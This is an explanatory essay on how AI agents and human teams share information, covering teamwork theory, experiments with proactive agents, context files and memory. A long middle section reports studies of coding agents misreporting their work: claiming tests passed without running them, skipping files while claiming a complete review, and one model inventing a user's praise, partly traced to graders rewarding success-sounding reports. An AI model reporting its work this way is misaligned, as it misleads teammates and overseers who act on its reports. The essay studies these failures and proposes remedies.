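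To fix this, Levesque and colleagues start with one person's commitment to a goal, *p*. The person believes that *p* is not yet true, wants it to become true, and keeps wanting it until they believe that it is true, that it never will be, or that their reason for wanting it, *q*, no longer holds. Partners in a joint goal need mutual belief on these points, so neither can end the commitment through a private discovery. Until they reach that mutual belief, each partner must be in one of these states:

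- The partner does not believe that *p* is true, and wants it to become true.
- The partner believes that *p* is true, and wants both of them to believe this mutually.
- The partner believes that *p* will never be true, and wants both of them to believe this mutually.

A partner who discovers alone that the goal has been achieved or is impossible stops pursuing it, but takes on a new goal of telling the other. Similarly, if the goal becomes pointless because the reason for it, *q*, no longer holds, the joint commitment lasts until both partners believe this. A partner who learns it alone therefore has to convince the other before the two can drop the work.

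In the database example, *p* is the conversion of all the records and *q* is the team's wish to make the move this week. When the engineer learned on Tuesday that *q* no longer held, the theory required the engineer to tell the agent. It would also require the agent to tell the engineer if it found that it could not convert the old address fields.

Levesque and colleagues assume that partners can always eventually reach mutual belief, although Halpern and Moses proved that this cannot be guaranteed when messages may get lost. Their theory also covers only what happens to the goal, so it doesn't help an agent decide whether to mention that it has switched to smaller batches or that it expects to finish on Wednesday.

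Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* lists failures that can happen when software agents lack a general duty to inform. Tambe's group had built simulated helicopter pilots for military training, with hand-written rules for when to communicate. In demonstrations in 1995 and 1996, a scout crashed into a hillside and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. Another pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle without telling anyone, so the company planned an unnecessary detour around it. The group wrote a rule for each failure, but new failures kept appearing. Tambe then gave the pilots a general model of teamwork, called STEAM, which uses the theory of joint goals to work out when they should communicate.

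### When is a message worth sending?

If every member announced every change immediately, the team could spend much of its time reading messages. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) describes an earlier method by Jennings in which agents announce that a joint goal has been achieved as soon as they believe it has. STEAM is more selective. Its developers supply the probability that members will fail to end a task together, the penalty if that happens, and the penalty for sending a message. A pilot sends a message if the probability multiplied by the first penalty exceeds the second.

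The same reasoning applies to any piece of information. A teammate should send a message if the chance that it changes what the recipient does, multiplied by the loss that change would prevent, is greater than the loss caused by the interruption.

Suppose that on Monday the agent has tested its program on the copy and is about to start on the real records. It could warn people that programs that read only the old format won't be able to read the converted records. If nobody stops the agent, the team will later spend three hours restoring the records. Reading a message and getting back to work takes each person three minutes. The chances below are invented.

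| Message | Recipients | Chance that it prevents the loss | Expected saving | Cost of interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning before the real conversion | Engineer | 5% | 9 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Warning before the real conversion | All five people | 50% | 90 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Warning before the real conversion | Support specialist | 45% | 81 minutes | 3 minutes |
| "Batch 17 finished without errors" | Engineer | 0.5% | 0.9 minutes | 3 minutes |
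| "Batch 17 finished without errors" | All five people | 1% | 1.8 minutes | 15 minutes |

Sending the warning to the engineer alone saves time overall, but sending it to all five people saves much more. Nearly all of the extra saving comes from the specialist, who knows about the invoicing program. Sending it only to the specialist would save 78 minutes after subtracting the time lost to the interruption, compared with 75 for the whole team. An agent that doesn't know who looks after the invoices would still do well to tell everyone. The message about batch 17 takes up more time than it saves, whether it goes to the engineer alone or to everyone, and an agent that sent one after each of 40 batches would teach people to ignore its messages, including the warning.

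The timing of a warning matters because the team must still be able to avoid the loss. By Tuesday afternoon, the agent has converted tens of thousands of records, and the same warning would come too late to spare the team most of the work of restoring them.

Deciding whether to send a message is much easier when people are writing to the agent. Typing "Stop converting, invoices go out on Friday" takes about a minute, and reading it takes the agent almost no effort. After Tuesday's call, each of the other four members may be 80% sure that the engineer has already told the agent. The remaining 20% chance of losing three hours is still an expected loss of 36 minutes, so each of them who has access to the agent should send the message. Three of the four messages may be redundant, but that is much better than everyone assuming that someone else has told the agent.

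The rule is harder for an agent to apply because it has to estimate the numbers. An agent that doesn't know about the invoicing program might estimate that its warning is very unlikely to matter. Developers who knew the missions set the costs for Tambe's pilots. A team can similarly list a few events that the agent must always announce, such as the start of any step it can't easily undo, so that the agent doesn't have to judge whether anyone will care.

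### Flying with an artificial pilot

Experiments with remotely piloted aircraft have measured pushing (volunteering information) and pulling (asking for it) in teams with an artificial member. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) compared 30 teams of three that flew a simulated aircraft and photographed targets. A navigator planned the route, a pilot controlled the aircraft and a photographer operated the camera, and they communicated by typed messages. For each target, the navigator had to give the pilot the speed and height limits, the pilot and photographer had to agree on settings that suited the camera, and the photographer had to report whether the picture was good.

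Ten teams had a synthetic pilot, a program that imitated human memory and skill but was not a language model. Ten had a novice human pilot. In the other ten, an experimenter played an expert pilot who gave and requested information at the right moments, following a script. Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, report these averages from the experiment:

| | Synthetic pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
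|---|---|---|---|
| Team score for a mission | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Efficiency at each target, out of 1,000 | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

Team scores did not differ significantly between the synthetic and novice groups, but teams with the synthetic pilot were less efficient at each target. Teams with the expert did best on both measures. They were also the most likely to overcome surprises the experimenters introduced, such as a new target, and their odds of doing so were about four times those of the novice teams.

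In Cooke and colleagues' counts, the teams with a synthetic pilot repeated requests more often than the other teams, but made fewer inquiries about one another's status in both the first and last missions. Cooke and colleagues describe these teams as doing more pulling (asking for information) than pushing (volunteering it). But the teams seem to have exchanged less information of both kinds, requested and volunteered, then asked again when it failed to arrive.

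The experiment cannot show how much of the expert's advantage came from sharing information, because the expert also flew better than the other pilots. The synthetic pilot had trouble with ordinary wording, so the researchers gave its teammates sample messages to follow. In four missions, the synthetic pilot failed to interact with its teammates at all. A language model would have far less difficulty reading the messages, but it would still have to recognise what the photographer needed before the photographer asked.

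A later experiment in the same simulator tested what teams do when technology fails. A trained experimenter posed as an AI pilot for 22 teams, each with two recruited players, over ten missions. Sometimes a display went blank, and sometimes the supposed AI made a mistake, such as flying on before the photographer had taken the picture. The researchers sorted the teams by performance and counted how often all members, including the pilot, pushed and pulled information.

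The eight best teams volunteered information in 1.18 messages a minute when everything worked, 1.59 during display failures and 2.04 when the pilot failed. The seven weakest teams sent 0.94, 1.42 and 1.50 such messages a minute, and their rates did not differ significantly between the two kinds of failure. The researchers had expected the best teams to ask fewer questions as they volunteered more, but their requests for information also rose, from 0.81 messages a minute in normal flight to 1.63 when the pilot failed. The total number of chat messages did not differ between the performance groups, so the best teams were not simply more talkative.

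These figures do not prove that pushing information made teams better, because the researchers counted the failures each team overcame when ranking its performance, and overcoming a failure required members to pass on information. The results do suggest a limit to the finding that better aircrews communicate less, which Endsley and Jones attribute to shared mental models. When a display or a teammate fails, members need more information than their knowledge of the routine provides.

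Current language models differ widely in how well they draw information out of a teammate. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in small teams with other programs. In one set of tasks, a teammate was scripted to hold the deciding fact without treating it as important, and the model had to keep asking until the teammate revealed it. Five leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, passed 88% of these tests on average, while seven open-weight models averaged 30%. Each model was scored only on problems it could solve alone when given all the facts, so the problems' difficulty is unlikely to explain the failures. But the test rewards asking for information rather than volunteering it, and human teammates, unlike these programs, might lose patience with repeated questions.

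### Agents that speak up in group discussions

An agent can also get people to volunteer information to one another. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) had 281 groups of five choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. There were ten facts about each city, but each person saw only some of the 30. The researchers divided the facts so that Myloria looked best to every individual, while all the facts together favoured Eldoron. A group could discover that Eldoron was the better choice only if its members shared what they alone knew.

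Groups worked without help, with a one-time reminder to share information, with a human facilitator, or with GPT-4o as a facilitator. Neither kind of facilitator had any facts about the cities. The model posted a message every 90 seconds and replied when someone addressed it. Groups with the model mentioned 2.9 more facts on average than groups without help, and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. Much of the gain seems to have come from quiet members. The model addressed someone directly in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the groups with the model, compared with 39% of the groups without help.

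The extra facts did not improve the decisions. Eldoron won in 23% of the groups with the model and 31% of the groups without help, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the groups with the model had added up the good and bad points their members mentioned, 63% of them would have chosen Eldoron. In terms of the decision rule, the facilitator brought out more information, but it rarely changed what the group did. The loss was small because discussions lasted only ten minutes and people did not find the facilitated task more demanding.

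An agent that brought in its own facts had more effect on decisions in *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (Schumann, Bader and colleagues, 2026). Groups of four or five baseball fans discussed 34 upcoming games in a chat and predicted either the winner or the total runs. In half of the discussions, an agent followed the conversation, looked for gaps in what the group knew, searched the web and posted short facts with their sources. It answered urgent questions quickly, but held back less urgent facts depending on how much the group had said since it last spoke.

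When groups predicted the winner, the agent reduced their average error by 25%. With the agent, they picked the right team in 76.4% of the games with a clear prediction and result, up from 60.0% without it. The agent had no significant effect on predictions of total runs, where groups did worse than chance with or without it. Schumann and colleagues suggest that facts help only when people know enough to use them. However, the difference between the two kinds of prediction narrowly missed statistical significance. Three of the four researchers work for Unanimous AI, which makes the discussion platform and the agents. The groups without the agent also had no other way to look things up in the discussion, so the experiment cannot separate the value of volunteering facts from that of having any search tool.

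*When May I Help You?* (Vitry, Maeder and colleagues, 2026) compared a reactive agent with a proactive one. Twenty-eight pairs tried to solve four puzzles in an escape room with a small humanoid robot that ran on GPT-4o. Apart from giving scheduled hints, the reactive robot spoke only when someone said its name. The proactive one responded to everything it heard, including remarks the two people made to each other, and spoke up after 90 seconds of silence. Pairs averaged 98 exchanges with the proactive robot and 29 with the reactive one.

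Thirteen of the 14 pairs with the reactive robot finished, compared with ten of the 14 with the proactive robot. Neither this difference nor the overall differences in solving time were significant. The clearest differences appeared among the 42 people who had experience with language models. Those with the proactive robot took longer on the first puzzle (922 seconds, compared with 776 with the reactive robot) and the second (906 compared with 581), but they were faster on the fourth (455 compared with 666).

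That last result probably says little about the robot's help. Vitry and colleagues think the proactive robot slowed pairs down so much that only the best reached the fourth puzzle in time. They also analysed partners as separate people, although each pair shared a solving time, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. Still, the biggest delay came on the second puzzle, where the robot had no special information and its deductions were based on things its listeners could also see.

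These experiments may disagree largely because the agents differed in how much they knew that the people didn't. The baseball agent found facts that the fans didn't have in front of them, and it waited for an opening before posting minor ones. The escape-room robot often talked when it had nothing new to contribute. The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this explanation. A better test would give every group the same agent with the same facts, and vary only whether it waits to be asked.

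For the data team, this suggests that the agent should volunteer what only it knows, such as when it will start on the real records and when it expects to finish. It doesn't need to announce that invoices go out on Fridays, because everyone else already knows. But if it learns that the invoicing program can't read the new format, it should say so at once, because it can't assume that the specialist has told the engineer. Deciding what to volunteer during a job is also different from deciding what to include in a final report, because by the time the team reads the report, it may be too late to prevent harm.

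### Volunteering help is different from volunteering facts

Offering to take over some of a person's work can suggest that they are not managing, whereas giving them a fact leaves them to decide what to do. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, studied how people react to such offers in two experiments with full-time workers in the United States. Participants read a short description of preparing a presentation for a client and imagined themselves in that situation. In it, they either asked for help or received an unrequested message beginning "Hey, let me help you with this". They then rated what Harari and Amir call self-threat, which includes how much the helper made them doubt their competence.

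In the first experiment, with 761 people, the average threat score for help from ChatGPT was 2.37 when the person had asked for it and 2.70 when they hadn't. For help from a colleague, the scores were 1.83 and 2.83. Unasked help was therefore about as threatening from a colleague as from ChatGPT, but people felt more comfortable asking a colleague. People who felt more threatened were less willing to accept the help or use the tool again.

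The second experiment, with 571 people, tested whether asking permission helps. The threat score was 2.47 when the person had requested help, 2.93 when an AI tool offered to start and waited for an answer, and 2.84 when it had already written a draft. The last two scores did not differ significantly, so asking first had no measurable benefit. Harari and Amir chose a presentation as the task because other people would judge the result, and they warn that the effect may be weaker for routine work. Their participants imagined one message from a tool they had no history with. Someone who works with an agent every day might stop minding its offers or come to resent them.

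The experiments tested only offers of help, so they are weak evidence against an agent that volunteers facts. A warning that the conversion is about to start does not imply a judgment of anyone's competence. The distinction can blur, though, because the engineer may react to being told that their backup script has an error much as they would to an offer to write the script for them.

Sometimes a team needs an agent to step in without being asked. In another part of their benchmark, Wu and colleagues tested whether models would step in when a teammate was struggling or a necessary task had no owner, without neglecting their own work. The five leading models passed 73% of these tests and the open-weight models 16%. Among the leading models, GPT-6 Astra passed 87% and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 54%. Wu and colleagues counted unasked help as a success, while the people in Harari and Amir's experiments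 reacted to it as a possible slight. The two findings are compatible because taking on a task with no owner doesn't question anyone's competence, and the struggling teammates in the benchmark were programs.

Unasked help also gives a team more to keep track of. Suppose the agent discovers on Monday that the invoicing program reads only the old format. If it tells the support specialist, the specialist can delay the move or ask for a new version of the program. If it rewrites the program itself, the invoices may go out on time, but the specialist is now responsible for software that changed without their knowledge. Harari and Amir suggest letting users choose how much initiative a system takes on each task. The data team could let the agent report any conflict it finds and fix errors in its own conversion program, but require it to wait for a request before changing anything another member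 looks after.

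## Can a team rely on an agent's report of its own work?

If an agent may fix its own program without asking, the team depends on its report to learn what it did. Suppose the agent in the database example spends Wednesday changing the 42,000 converted records back to the old format. Its program fails on 800 records with old address fields, so these stay in the new format, which the invoicing program can't read. The agent then sends the engineer a report, which could mislead the team in four ways.

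| Failure | What the agent writes | Why it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | "All 42,000 records are back in the old format." | 800 are not. |
| Omission | "I ran the reverse conversion on the customer records." | The agent never counted the results, and doesn't mention this. |
| Misleading emphasis | "I restored 98% of the records with no data loss. A few edge cases remain." | Every word is true, but the edge cases are 800 customers who won't get an invoice on Friday. |
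| Silence about a known problem | "The reverse conversion has finished." | The agent saw the 800 errors and made its program skip those records. |

A selective report leaves out something a teammate needed to know, even if every sentence in it is true.

All four failures occur in practice. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) describes an agent that reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched the text of the test files without running them. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), agents asked to review a set of files often skipped some without saying so. *Trilemma* (2026) gives an example of misleading emphasis. While arguing with other agents over who should take which task, one agent disclosed that the person it represented was badly unprepared, but presented this as a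 "chance to grow and learn". Agents that misled others in this way often described their behaviour as honest because they had invented nothing.

In *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026), a shop's agent noted in its private reasoning that the system could cancel only whole orders, not individual items. It didn't tell the customer, who confirmed the cancellation. When another version of the agent mentioned the restriction, the customer decided not to cancel.

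These failures can all occur without an intention to deceive. *MCAIR* (2026) treats a false report of completion as a mismatch between the report and the log, so researchers can check for one without knowing why it arose.

### How often do reports and logs disagree?

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 agent reports with records of the work they described. The reports came from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions that developers had agreed to share. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim contradicted the records or went beyond what they supported, and 13% contained three or more such claims. Yang and colleagues also analysed 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected. Of these, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved, often alongside real edits and passing tests.

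Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives much lower figures. On a shared set of tasks, an automated check flagged 0.59% of training runs by Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18% by Mythos 5.1 because the model's final report contradicted what it had done. This check caught only clear-cut contradictions, whereas Yang and colleagues counted any claim that the evidence didn't support. Together, the figures suggest that agents seldom make blatantly false reports but often exaggerate. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* also found that agents rarely created a false impression of success in ordinary sessions, though often enough to matter given how much code they write.

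The rates were far higher when Smyth and colleagues gave 12 models long but feasible review jobs, such as checking a payments program before release. All the files fitted in each model's context window, and the researchers counted a file as opened if the agent had read even one line unique to it. Agents still left at least one file unopened in 68% of 1,140 runs. In 80% of those incomplete runs, the report either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap.

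The table shows the eight models that ran in their developers' own software. The last three columns are percentages of each model's incomplete runs.

| Model | Runs with an unopened file | Claimed a complete review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
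| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |

Gemini refused three of the five jobs, so its figures come from 40 runs rather than 100. The other four models, which have downloadable weights, gave misleading reports in 65% to 85% of their incomplete runs. Smyth and colleagues used large, scattered sets of files because smaller ones did not reliably produce the problem, so these rates would not apply to every job.

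An agent can also do a job well and still misreport it. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested five models and confirmed false claims of completion from each, ranging from 17 for Claude Opus to 55 for Claude Sonnet. Every model made some of these claims in runs that fully passed the task's checks.

Newer models seem to report more accurately. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra on coding tasks chosen to provoke misleading final reports. When a task needed a search tool that wasn't working, GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely as GPT-6 Astra not to mention the problem.

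A good result on one test may not carry over to another. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a guide to an earlier Anthropic system card, Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of coding sessions in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. Yet in Smyth and colleagues' experiment, 75% of Fable 5's incomplete reviews were misleading. One possible reason is that a failed session contains errors the model can mention, whereas an agent that skips a file has to notice the omission.

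### A fix that had not reached production

In one real case described by Yang and colleagues, an agent wrote a fix for a live service, uploaded it and reported that the production system was "deployed and healthy". A health check had actually succeeded, but its result was for an older version of the code. Later checks showed that the old version was still running and the new one had not started.

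In another case, an agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the work to the wrong place. The user questioned the report only because the page for the original request still showed conflicts.

Anthropic describes a false report from its own workplace, where someone had asked Fable 5.1 to track how many alerts in a row had received no human response. The model claimed that a user, whose name it had made up, had told it "well done Claude!" and reset the count. A teammate who saw the new count would have believed that somebody was answering the alerts. Anthropic found erratic behaviour of this general kind in fewer than 0.001% of the model responses it monitored.

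### Why do reports go wrong?

An agent's report has to compress a lot of work into a few sentences. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied more than 5,000 SWE-chat sessions, in which agents took a median of 59 actions and made a median of four claims in the final report. On average, the report mentioned about one action in eleven. A model that read only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log.

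A report has to omit some actions, because one that mentioned them all would be as long as the log. But Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the work, which compression does not explain. For example, an agent that planned to test every batch in a conversion but stopped testing halfway through might still report testing throughout. The comparison was coarse, since it sorted all plans, actions and claims into six broad types.

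On a long job, early steps may also have dropped out of the context window by the time the agent writes its report. This is unlikely to explain Smyth and colleagues' results, because they chose files that fitted in the window. Delegation can have a similar effect, because the main agent receives only a summary from each subagent. When Smyth and colleagues required six models to use subagents, the agents were more likely to open every file. But when a review was still incomplete, the report was misleading in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. They cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

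Training may reward reports that sound successful. If a grader sees only the final message, an agent that claims to have read every file may score higher than one that admits to skipping some. Smyth and colleagues also suggest that overly easy training tasks could contribute. If the agent always finishes its tasks, doing the work and claiming to have done it earn the same reward, so the agent never learns the difference.

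Smyth and colleagues did not test either explanation, but other evidence supports the first. OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 94% of their incomplete reviews. Yang and colleagues cite a related case, Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model trained to predict tool output learned to add assurances of success. These assurances raised its scores from a judging model without making its predictions more accurate.

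The evidence that instructions to be brief cause selective reports is less direct. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) examined conflicts between a user's stored preference and a written procedure. In 887 runs, the model settled the conflict by calling a tool. In 98.8% of these, it wrote no accompanying text, so the user could not tell from the response that there had been a conflict. An instruction meant to resolve such conflicts also made the models less likely to mention them. The experiment used older open models and did not test requests for short answers. Still, an agent asked for one-line updates may not have room to mention a problem.

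### Why can a selective report do more harm than silence?

If the agent sends nothing on Wednesday, the engineer doesn't know whether the records are back in the old format, and will probably check before Friday. If it reports that the reverse conversion has finished, the engineer has no obvious reason to check. The engineer then tells the support specialist, and the mistake about 800 customers becomes part of their common ground. The specialist tells customers to expect their invoices.

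Silence can mislead too, as when the specialist took the agent's lack of questions as a sign that it had heard about the postponement. But people may still think to ask when an agent has said nothing, whereas a report appears to settle the matter.

Smyth and colleagues hid defects in the files to measure how many incomplete reviews missed. Agents that had opened every file missed 32% of the defects, agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58%, and agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77%. The admissions were still less dangerous than the false claims, because readers knew that somebody had to look at the remaining files.

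Yang and colleagues point out that a person or agent who continues the work later will probably read the report rather than retrace the actions behind it, so a false claim that passes the first review may never be checked again. They did not test how reports affect readers' decisions, so it is uncertain how much less people check after receiving one.

### Which remedies work?

Telling an agent to be honest may not stop it from making false claims. *Trilemma* found that adding an instruction never to lie on the represented person's behalf did not reduce the rate of false claims. In 18 of the 20 cases where an agent recognised that a claim was false, it argued its doubts away.

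**Linking claims to evidence.** Yang and colleagues recommend that agents give, for each claim in a report, the version it concerns, how they checked it and the record that supports it. The "deployed and healthy" claim would have been easy to question if the agent had shown the health check, with its older version number, beside it. Links work less well for claims about outcomes, such as "the fault is gone", because an agent can link to an edit without having tested whether it worked. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore suggest that software mark any claimed outcome that no logged action verified. Neither study tested whether these changes help readers.

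A template with fixed fields can require the agent to list unfinished items and departures from the plan. An empty field is easier to notice than a missing sentence, and a required answer leaves less room for misleading emphasis. But the agent can still fill in a field incorrectly. Smyth and colleagues asked every agent to describe how it had scoped its review, and most incomplete reviews were still misleading. Where possible, ordinary software should fill in the fields. For example, a database query can count the records still in the new format without relying on the agent's report.

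A team can use a second model to check an agent's report against the log. Yang and colleagues built a checker that uses GPT-6 Astra to do this, guided by a list of common errors. It caught 87% of the claims that human reviewers had marked as false or unsupported, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When they only asked the same model, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?", it caught 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. Some checkers accept far too many claims. A model that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used judged 67% of a sample of claims to be supported, while a person reading the same logs accepted 36%. A second model is therefore most useful for directing people to doubtful claims, and a team should first check a few claims itself and compare its verdicts with the model's. Both checkers were used on coding sessions, where the log contains most of the evidence. A recruiter's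 agent might leave no comparable record of whether a candidate had agreed to a date.

**Spot checks.** Checking a few claims directly avoids relying on another model's judgment, but a small sample can miss a small problem. If the engineer opens 50 of the 42,000 records at random, there is a 38% chance of missing all 800 faulty ones. A single query that counts every record by format would find them all. Yang and colleagues advise people to make such checks a routine part of review, not just a response to suspicion, and to concentrate on claims that someone is about to act on. The engineer could skip checking the number of test files, but should confirm the record format before telling the specialist that invoices can go out.

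These methods catch different errors. The second model can look for claims that the log contradicts, but if the log contains no evidence about the invoicing program, somebody has to run that program on a restored record.

### What should an agent always report?

More complete reports might simply go unread. Many of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed already skimmed agents' summaries, and a longer report would give them more to skip. But a report can leave out most of the agent's actions, which remain in the log, as long as it always includes the facts that would change what a teammate does next:

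- any part of the request that the agent did not finish
- any departure from the plan or instructions, including a workaround
- any change that is hard to undo or affects something another person looks after
- any important result that the agent has not checked
- any decision that someone needs to make, with the deadline.

If one of these applies, it should come first, since a reader who skims may stop after the opening lines. A report to the data team could then be short: "800 of the 42,000 records are still in the new format, so Friday's invoices for those customers will fail. My program could not convert their old address fields, and I skipped them. The other 41,200 are back in the old format, according to a count I ran after the last batch. I have not tested the invoicing program. Someone needs to decide by noon on Thursday whether I should restore the 800 from the backup."

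## Can written records replace an agent's missing memory of the team?

A good report on the 800 records helps the people who read it on Wednesday, but an agent that starts a new session on Thursday won't have that report or Tuesday's decision in its context window unless somebody has saved them where the agent will find them. *Agent Team Work Zone* (2026), a manual for software that saves agent teams' work in files, points out that without saved records, a person has to act as the team's memory. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, cites research by Vasilopoulos in which coding agents lost track of a project's conventions between sessions and repeated known mistakes.

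### Ways to carry knowledge into a new session

| Method | Who writes it | When the agent reads it | Can people inspect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retyping or pasting | A person, again in each session | As soon as the person sends it | Yes, in that session's conversation |
| Context file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md | Usually people, sometimes an agent | At the start of each session | Yes, but they can't see which lines the agent applies |
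| Automatic memory | The agent | When the software selects an entry, at the start or later | Often, but they may not see which entries the software selected |
| Searchable store of notes | People, agents or both | When the agent searches it | Yes, if the store has a readable display |
| Shared repository of goals, plans and meeting records | The whole team and its agents | When an instruction or a search leads the agent to a file | Yes, though there may be too much to read |

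A context file takes up room in the context window whether or not the agent needs it for the task, so it has to be fairly short. A store can hold far more, but the agent sees a note only if it looks for it. On Tuesday the database agent had clear instructions and no errors, so it had no reason to search. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) proposes that agents read the team's store of decisions, reasons and discoveries at the start of every session and add to it at the end. This would help an agent that starts a session on Thursday, but not one whose session has been running since Monday.

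Automatic memory saves people the most writing, but makes it hard for them to know what the agent remembers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MemoSync*, interviewed 12 developers who regularly used coding agents. One opened an agent's memory and found over a thousand lines, many of them details of how it had carried out old tasks. Ten usually checked the memory only when a result was wrong. Context files had a similar problem. Eleven developers rarely read their growing files in full and could not confirm which rules the agent followed. Seven had asked the agent to repeat what it remembered, but then they had to rely on the agent's own account.

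The same researchers built a program in which the agent proposes things to remember, and the developer approves them and decides whether each one applies to a session, a project or all their work. Before each task, the developer sees which items the agent will use, and afterwards a separate copy of the agent checks whether the agent followed them. In an experiment with 132 people, those who used this program did significantly better on web programming tasks than those with automatic memory or a context file. They also had, on average, the most accurate beliefs about what the agent remembered. They checked and corrected the memory more often without reporting a higher workload. Each participant worked alone with an agent, so the experiment doesn't show whether a team could keep a shared memory in order this way.

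*cotomi Act* (Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared record for office work. The agent operates a web browser. If the user agrees, it also watches the user's browsing and turns what it sees into a task board, a timeline and a wiki. The user and the agent can both edit these, but the user must approve any change the agent proposes to the task board.

Oyamada and colleagues tested the wiki on simulated office tasks, such as filling in forms. The agent's success rate rose by up to 10 percentage points, from about 51%, as the wiki covered more kinds of task. For ordering items from a catalogue, it rose from about 75% to 99% once the agent could look up 48 written procedures. These procedures came from agents' successful runs, whereas a record of real browsing would also contain mistakes and interruptions. A browsing record that shows how someone orders a laptop would also leave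 out what five people agreed on a call.

### What goes into a context file?

Context files are the most common way for software projects to give agents lasting instructions. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites a study by Galster and colleagues that compared eight such methods and found that fewer than 20% of projects used the more advanced ones. In *Guardrails Beat Guidance* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues collected 679 context files from GitHub and sorted their 25,532 rules. About 65% were specific to the project, such as where to find an access key, and the rest were general advice, such as to run the tests before saving a change.

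After Tuesday's call, the data team might give its agents this file:

```
Customer records: instructions for agents

- Before changing real records, run "make test-data" on the copy.
- Do not convert closed accounts. The auditors need them in their
  original format.
- Invoices go out every Friday. The invoicing program can read only
  the old format, so any record in the new format on a Friday means
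  a customer without an invoice.
- The engineer and the team lead can start or cancel a job. If anyone
  else asks you to stop, pause and check with one of them.
- Decision, Tuesday 10 March: we have postponed the move to the new
  format until the week of 16 March, when the new invoicing program
  will be ready. You can keep testing on the copy.
```

An agent could probably work out the first instruction from the code, but it would have to learn the rest from people. Including the reasons makes the file more useful than a list of orders, because an agent can adapt if the invoice run moves to another day. But someone will have to update the line about invoices when the new program arrives, or the file will mislead the next agent.

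Even this file might not have stopped the conversion, because an agent that read it on Monday may not notice a line that someone added on Tuesday. The engineer would still have to send the agent a message.

### Do context files improve an agent's work?

More than 60,000 public software projects include a context file, but the largest comparison found no significant benefit. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from the history of 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written context files. It also used 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a standard test based on real problem reports, whose projects had no such files. Each agent attempted every task without a context file and with one that an agent had generated. On the 138 tasks, each agent also tried the developers' own file. An agent succeeded if its code passed all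 the task's tests.

The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the files had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Type of context file | Tasks | Average change in success | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by an agent | 300 from SWE-bench | −0.5% | 0.87 |
| Generated by an agent | 138 from the 12 projects | −2% | 0.37 |
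| Written by developers | 138 from the 12 projects | +2.4% | 0.21 |

Agents did significantly better with developer-written files than with generated ones (p = 0.038), though neither kind made a significant difference compared with having no file. Generated files raised the cost of running the agents by 20% on the SWE-bench tasks and 23% on the other tasks, and developer-written files raised it by slightly less.

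The agents acted on what the files said. When a file mentioned a package manager called uv, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which helps explain the extra cost. Many files contain an overview of the project, but these overviews did not help agents find the relevant code sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to leave out generated files for now and write down only what an agent needs and cannot find in the project's other documentation.

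A smaller experiment also found no clear effect on success. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran Claude Code on 15 tasks and Codex on 17, repeating each task three times under each of three conditions. With no context, Claude Code passed 53% of its runs and Codex 59%. With the full context file in the prompt, they passed 56% and 57%. With wiki pages they could consult when they chose, they passed 56% and 53%.

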